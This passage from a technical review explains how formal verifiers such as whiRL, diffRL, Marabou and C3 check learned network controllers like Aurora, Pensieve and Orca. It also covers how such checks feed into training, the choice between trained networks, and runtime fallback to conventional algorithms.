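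diffRL's main contribution is that nobody has to know the right action in advance, so it can check behaviour under ordinary conditions, which the earlier requirements mostly left out. This also makes its queries much harder than whiRL's, whose narrow input ranges fix the behaviour of many neurons from the start. diffRL's wide ranges leave the behaviour of most neurons open, and each query contains two copies of the network.

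### What a one-step comparison misses

A network that ignores its inputs and always does the same thing passes every property of this kind. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend the properties as safety checks for policies that already earn good rewards. But a policy can earn a good average reward and still ignore its inputs in part of the input range. If Pensieve also chooses the lowest bitrate for inputs slightly different from those in whiRL's counterexamples, then both copies in diffRL give the same output, and diffRL finds no violation.

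The same is true of Aurora's loop on a free link, where the direction never changes from an increase to a decrease. The fault is in the sequence, so to find it a solver must connect one decision to the next observation, as whiRL and the chained networks in NN4SysBench do.

Zangooei and colleagues point out that a one-step property covers a state no matter how the system got there. They are right, so a proof of robustness holds at every step of every run that stays within the covered range. However, the proof limits each reaction separately, not their combined effect. For example, one slightly wrong throughput reading stays in Pensieve's history for eight decisions. It could lower the quality by two levels at the first decision, which the property allows, and the lower bitrate then becomes an input to the next. After a few steps, the disturbed and undisturbed runs may differ in every input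 by far more than 0.01, and the proof no longer limits how far apart their decisions can be.

Combining the two methods would mean comparing two whole runs, with k copies of the network for each run. For the larger Pensieve network, a comparison over eight decisions would need 16 copies and 14,336 ReLUs. The solvers timed out on many queries with just two copies over the full input ranges, so for now such a check would probably need narrow ranges like whiRL's or a much smaller network.

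## What the findings meant for training and deployment

A proof about a controller is useful only if it still holds in deployment. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs, took the most probable action where Pensieve and DeepRM originally draw one at random, and left out any rules that engineers use to override the network. They therefore want readers to take the faults they found "with a grain of salt", and their proofs need the same caution.

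A developer can remove some of these differences by running the same network that the solver checked. The retrained Aurora earned similar rewards to the original, so using it should not reduce performance much, although someone would have to repeat the performance tests. A video player can also take Pensieve's most probable bitrate instead of drawing one at random. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that in the standard mathematical model of such tasks, there is always a policy without randomness that does at least as well as any other. A particular trained network may still do worse without its random draws.

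For the overruling rules, they suggest writing them into whiRL's transition relation. Suppose a rule takes over whenever a condition o(x) is true and then chooses the action c(x). For a requirement about single decisions, two queries cover the whole system:

- P(x) ∧ ¬o(x) ∧ Q(N(x)) looks for inputs on which the network acts and is wrong.
- P(x) ∧ o(x) ∧ Q(c(x)) looks for inputs on which the rule acts and is wrong.

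If both queries return UNSAT, the system meets the requirement even if the network alone does not. The query about the rule contains no neural network, so it should be quick to solve. When a property covers several decisions, the transition relation has to include the rule, because the rule changes what the network observes next. For example, if the rule makes Pensieve download a chunk at 4,300 kbps, the next "last bitrate" input must be 4,300, whatever the network would have picked.

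Conditions also differ between the simulators where developers train these controllers and the real networks where they expect them to work. The usual theoretical guarantees for machine learning assume that inputs follow the same statistical distribution in both. Training on live traffic helps only until a route changes or new senders appear. Eliyahu and colleagues see this mismatch as a major reason to verify such controllers, since a proof about a range of inputs holds however often each input occurs.

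### Acceptance tests during training

In software development, an acceptance test is a list of checks that a program must pass before anyone uses it. Eliyahu and colleagues propose acceptance tests for learned controllers. The developer writes down the requirements, runs whiRL at intervals during training, and stops training only once the network passes.

The researchers tested this idea by checking Aurora and Pensieve during training. Neither of Aurora's two failed requirements had held at any stage. They do not say whether Pensieve's failed requirement ever held.

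More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have fixed Aurora. If the reward determines which requirements a network learns, as Eliyahu and colleagues suspect, the timing of a failure helps to diagnose it. A requirement that never holds suggests that the reward or the training data do too little to teach it. One that holds and later fails, as happened with some of the Pensieve queries in diffRL's checks, suggests that further training is causing the failure.

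Developers can use formal verification as an acceptance test repeatedly without making it less reliable, because a proof holds for every input in its range no matter how many earlier networks failed. If they instead retrain until a network does well on a fixed set of recordings, they may end up with one that works well only on those recordings. A proof doesn't cover inputs outside its range, so a bad network can still pass if the requirements are too narrow.

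Verification time is manageable for small networks. A developer could run the quick checks after every training episode and leave the checks that take hours for the final candidates.

Eliyahu and colleagues list three ways to use a counterexample: train for longer or on more data, add the counterexample to the training data, or write a rule that overrides the network in that situation. Adding it to the data is harder with reinforcement learning because there is no set of labelled examples to extend. The developer has to make the simulator produce the situation, which may be impossible if the counterexample is spurious.

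### Designing a network that a solver can check

In their work on whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues recommend piecewise-linear neurons, such as ReLUs, because many solvers support them. They also advise against inputs that depend tightly on one another. In Pensieve, for example, throughputs and download times are linked, so the verifiers had to fix one of the two in every query.

The 2019 DeepRM checks also suggest leaving out inputs that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the colours in DeepRM's diagram.

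Judging by the retrained Aurora, following the advice about neurons does little harm to performance. The advice also matters less now that some solvers can handle Aurora's original neurons. Removing inputs should not harm performance either, provided that they really are irrelevant.

Removing dependent inputs may make learning harder. Pensieve could receive the sizes of past chunks instead of their throughputs. Each size follows from the chosen bitrate, so a verification query would no longer have to multiply two unknowns. But the network would have to learn that throughput is size divided by time. DeepRM's designers found that describing each job with three numbers worked less well than using a grid of 400, so a format convenient for a solver can be worse for learning. Eliyahu and colleagues did not test how a redesigned Pensieve would perform.

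### Choosing between trained networks

Aurora networks with equal rewards can have different faults, partly because their starting weights and the order of their training examples vary by chance. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used Marabou to choose between such networks without defining a good decision.

They assume that good policies make similar decisions, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. They call this the "Karenina hypothesis", after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. A network that strongly disagrees with the others is therefore suspect. The method works as follows:

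1. Train many networks and keep those with high rewards under training conditions.
2. Choose a range of unfamiliar inputs. For each pair of networks, find the largest difference between their outputs on any input in that range.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its largest differences from the others.
4. Remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

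In step 2, the solver checks whether the two networks' outputs can differ by at least α when both receive the same input. Each answer halves the remaining interval for α, as in whiRL 2.0's search for the sharpest decrease on a free link.

As an invented example, suppose that the largest difference is 2 between networks A and B, 10 between A and C, and 12 between B and C. Averaging each network's two differences gives scores of 6 for A, 7 for B and 11 for C, so C is removed first.

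For Aurora, the unfamiliar conditions were links with shallow buffers where the sender could start at up to eight times the link's capacity. At eight times capacity, a link with almost no buffer drops about 87% of packets. Only seven of the 16 high-reward networks could handle this heavy congestion.

The method removed all nine bad networks from the set of 16, starting with the four worst. It kept three good ones, including the one that scored best in simulation. Three networks picked at random would all be good only about 6% of the time. The method also removed four good networks, but that hardly matters to someone who needs just one. It worked again on a new set of Aurora networks trained on longer interactions, of 400 steps instead of 50.

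*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, the longer version of this study, reports that Aurora required 24,000 verification queries. All but 12 finished within 12 hours each, on a single processor with 2 GB of memory.

It also tests whether simpler methods could replace the solver. A gradient method starts from one input and moves towards inputs on which two networks differ more, but it can miss the largest difference. A single-step version matched the solver's result for 70 of the 120 pairs in the main Aurora experiment, and a repeated-step version did so for 104. When the rule was to remove a quarter of the networks each time, both versions still left only good networks. Under one of the study's two other removal rules, each version let a bad network through.

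For Aurora, the solver was safer but not always necessary. It made more difference in two standard control exercises, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. In both, a gradient method kept bad networks under all three removal rules.

Good networks also agree only relative to bad ones, and two good networks can still make very different choices on some input in the range. Among the networks that the method removed in the main Aurora experiment, the largest difference between two networks' outputs averaged 21 for good pairs and 26 for bad pairs. By Aurora's formula, an output of 21 raises the sending rate by about half in one interval, while an output of 0 leaves it unchanged. After longer training, the gap between good and bad pairs was clearer, with averages of about 9 and 25.

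Marabou proves limits on how much the networks can disagree, up to the precision of the search, but the idea that agreeing networks perform well is a hypothesis. That hypothesis would fail if all the networks made the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they learn from the same reward and simulator. For example, if Pensieve's reward makes every copy too cautious on short videos, the copies will agree and the method will keep them. Written requirements can catch a shared fault like this, so it makes sense to run an acceptance test on the remaining networks.

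### Penalties for breaking a written rule

A developer can also make a requirement part of training. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) did this with Aurora in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To stop it from taking more and more of a shared link, they wrote a short program that detects three consecutive increases in its sending rate during training. Whenever this happens, Aurora receives a penalty of 4.5 instead of its normal reward. Penalties smaller than 2 did not change its behaviour enough, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning.

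Ordinary Aurora broke the rule in 9% to 11% of timesteps, and the version trained with penalties broke it in about 0.34%. Both reached a similar reward, but the second needed about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000. Yerushalmi and colleagues counted violations in simulated runs and did not try to prove that the version trained with penalties obeys the rule.

The rule also conflicts with whiRL's eventual-increase requirement, and no deterministic network with Aurora's inputs can satisfy both. On a perfectly free link, Aurora's 30 inputs have the same values in every interval, so a deterministic network makes the same decision every time. It can avoid three increases in a row only by never speeding up, which violates the requirement.

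Random draws during training and small changes in latency reduce the effect of this conflict, which may be why the reward barely fell. But the program checks only Aurora's actions, so it also penalises Aurora for speeding up on an empty link, where speeding up is right. The rule also depends on past actions, which Aurora's inputs do not directly include. Adding the last few actions to the inputs would let Aurora alternate based on what it did before.

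### Training with proofs in the loop

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) went further and ran a verifier at every step of training Orca, a learned congestion controller that combines CUBIC with a neural network. CUBIC makes most of the adjustments to the congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once. At intervals, the neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the window by 2²ᵃ, which can cut it to a quarter or quadruple it.

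On emulated links, Orca showed faults similar to those that solvers had found in Aurora. In one run, delays were low and CUBIC's suggested window was above 100, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50 and left much of the link unused. This resembles whiRL's counterexample in which Aurora keeps slowing down on a free link. In another run, random noise of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca keep the window small. Custard and diffRL's Aurora network were similarly sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Orca is a different system, so its faults don't confirm any particular Aurora counterexample, but they show that learned congestion controllers can fail in these ways when packets are flowing.

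C3 uses performance and robustness requirements. For performance, the window must not grow if recent queueing delays, on a scale from 0 to 1, have all been at least 0.75, and it must not shrink if they have all been at most 0.25. For robustness, an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier calculates bounds on how much the window could change across a whole range of delays, with the other inputs held at their current values. C3 then scores the network by the share of the range between those bounds that meets the requirement. If the window must not shrink and the bounds on its change are −10 and +30, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. The network would learn little from a simple pass or fail, since it would nearly always fail early in training.

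The training reward combines Orca's usual reward R with the verifier's score V:

(1 − λ)R + λV

Yang and colleagues got the best balance with λ = 0.25. They also split the range of delays into five parts during training, because the bounds are tighter on narrow ranges. The score is less useful as a guide when the calculated range lies entirely outside the permitted one, because it is then 0 whether the violation is small or large.

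They compared C3 with Orca on 18 artificial patterns of changing bandwidth and four recordings from real networks, including commercial mobile ones. For these tests they used 50 slices of the delay range at each step:

| | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices proved, long queues | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Slices proved, short queues | 14–43% | 67–75% |
| Steps with a full robustness proof | Under 5% | 44–70% |
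| Largest loss of link use under 5% noise | 18% | 2% |

Training for the performance requirement also reduced delay. C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay, which only the worst 5% of measurements exceed, was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with shallow buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with deep buffers. C3 used the link at least as well as Orca with shallow buffers, but used 7.5% less of the capacity on mobile links with deep buffers. A larger λ cut delays further but left more of the link's capacity unused. Verification also slowed training from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2.

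C3's verifier fully proved the performance requirement in only 50% to 71% of steps, depending on the links and the length of the queue, so the other steps had no guarantee. Each certificate also allows only the delay to vary, while whiRL's requirement about heavy loss let all of Aurora's inputs vary. A proof can fail even when the controller behaves correctly, because the calculated bounds can be too wide. Part of C3's lead may therefore come from training that favours networks with tight bounds, and not only from better behaviour. The lower delays and the smaller effect of noise are direct measurements, so they do not depend on the bounds.

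C3 does not support requirements about sequences of decisions, because those need a model of how the network link responds. Its one-step rule can still exclude some bad sequences. If the window never shrinks while queues are short, a sender cannot keep slowing down on a free link, although it could stay at a low rate forever.

The training curves also matter for whiRL's acceptance test, because Orca's score from the verifier fell as its ordinary reward rose. Aurora had simply not learned two of whiRL's requirements from its reward, but Orca's reward seems to have pushed the network away from good worst-case behaviour, in which case longer training makes the problem worse.

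Yang and colleagues also mention Ouroboros, which finds counterexamples during training and adds them to the data. Its search works only for supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer. Yang and colleagues later developed C3 into *Canopy*, which also uses a graded result from the verifier to guide training.

### Handing over to a conventional algorithm

Developers cannot write a requirement for every situation in advance. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) proposed monitoring the neural network while it runs and switching to a conventional algorithm when its decisions no longer seem reliable. They tested the idea on Pensieve, switching to Buffer-Based, a simple algorithm that chooses the bitrate according to how full the buffer is.

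They compared three warning signs:

- **Unfamiliar conditions.** A classifier learns what throughput looks like in the training data. In service, it receives the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs, along with the same two numbers for several earlier moments, and reports whether the pattern looks familiar.
- **Disagreement about the action.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different starting weights, each give probabilities for the six bitrates. The monitor drops the two copies furthest from the average and measures how far apart the other three are.
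- **Disagreement about the future.** Five networks estimate how much reward is still to come, and the monitor compares their estimates in the same way.

A single odd reading should not trigger a switch, so the classifier must report unfamiliar conditions three times in a row. The other two monitors measure how much the disagreement varies over five decisions and also require repeated warnings.

A monitor with sensitive thresholds loses Pensieve's advantage on ordinary connections, while one with tolerant thresholds keeps using Pensieve for too long on strange ones. To compare the three signs fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well under training conditions, then tested them under other conditions. They used recordings from Norwegian 3G and Belgian 4G networks and four artificial patterns of throughput.

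Without a monitor, Pensieve beat Buffer-Based when training and test conditions matched but typically did worse when they differed, sometimes by a large margin. Rotman and colleagues describe their results as preliminary but conclude that switching can keep most of the benefit while avoiding the worst losses. How well switching works depends heavily on the choice of warning sign.

Unlike a proof made beforehand, a monitor can react to conditions that nobody foresaw. But it gives no guarantee and needs time to react, as Pensieve's failure on short videos shows. For the real recordings, the classifier uses five consecutive pairs of mean and standard deviation, each calculated from ten throughputs, so it needs 14 downloads for its first complete sample and 16 for three warnings in a row. whiRL's longest counterexample is a video of nine chunks, which ends before the first sample is complete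 unless the classifier fills in missing values.

Even with enough data, the classifier might not flag the counterexamples, because it uses only throughput, and a fast, steady connection may resemble its training data. The counterexamples are unusual in having few remaining chunks. Monitors that compare several networks could detect this only if the networks' outputs differ, but all five will make the same wrong choice if they have learned to start with low quality.

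whiRL's check needs no warning sign, because it examines short videos before any viewer watches one. The developer can then add a fixed rule for them and leave the monitor to deal with surprises.

Adding a monitor complicates the proofs because Buffer-Based makes some of the decisions. Standard deviations and the measure of disagreement between probabilities are not linear, so whiRL could not express exactly when a switch happens. It could instead over-approximate by allowing a switch at any time. For a requirement about a single decision, the developer would then need to show that both Pensieve and Buffer-Based meet it. If they do, the combined system does too, however unreliable the monitor is.

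A sender could also use the neural network only for inputs in a range covered by a solver's proof, and use a conventional algorithm for the rest. Checking whether an input lies in such a range takes almost no time. However, this would work poorly with diffRL's results for Aurora, because those proofs presumably don't cover links without any loss. The sender would then switch to the conventional algorithm whenever the link had no loss.

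### Faults with real viewers

In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared methods of choosing the bitrate on Puffer, a streaming service with real viewers. Rotman and colleagues cite that work for the findings that Pensieve performs badly when conditions differ from those in its training and that Buffer-Based does remarkably well across a wide variety of networks. Their own experiments on emulated connections agreed with these findings.

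These findings broadly fit the solvers' results, since most of the clear failures that solvers found in Pensieve and DeepRM also involve inputs unlike those in training, such as very short videos or jobs of unfamiliar sizes. The match does not extend to particular faults, because a low average score with real viewers could come from freezing, poor picture quality or frequent bitrate changes, whereas whiRL's counterexamples for Pensieve involve only poor quality on short videos.

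The solvers' results are also not direct evidence about commercial services, because the researchers either took the networks from research code or trained their own. Huawei, which makes network equipment, partly funded work by Amir, Maayan and colleagues on choosing between Aurora networks. This shows some industrial interest in the method, but it is not evidence that any product relies on it.

An operator with a learned controller could check fairly easily whether a solver's counterexamples matter. Each requirement pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output, so a short program can apply it to recorded decisions. For Pensieve, the program would count the videos in which every chunk arrived quickly but the player kept choosing the lowest quality. The count would show how often viewers encounter the fault, which a solver cannot measure, and the recorded inputs would supply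 realistic ranges for the next round of queries.
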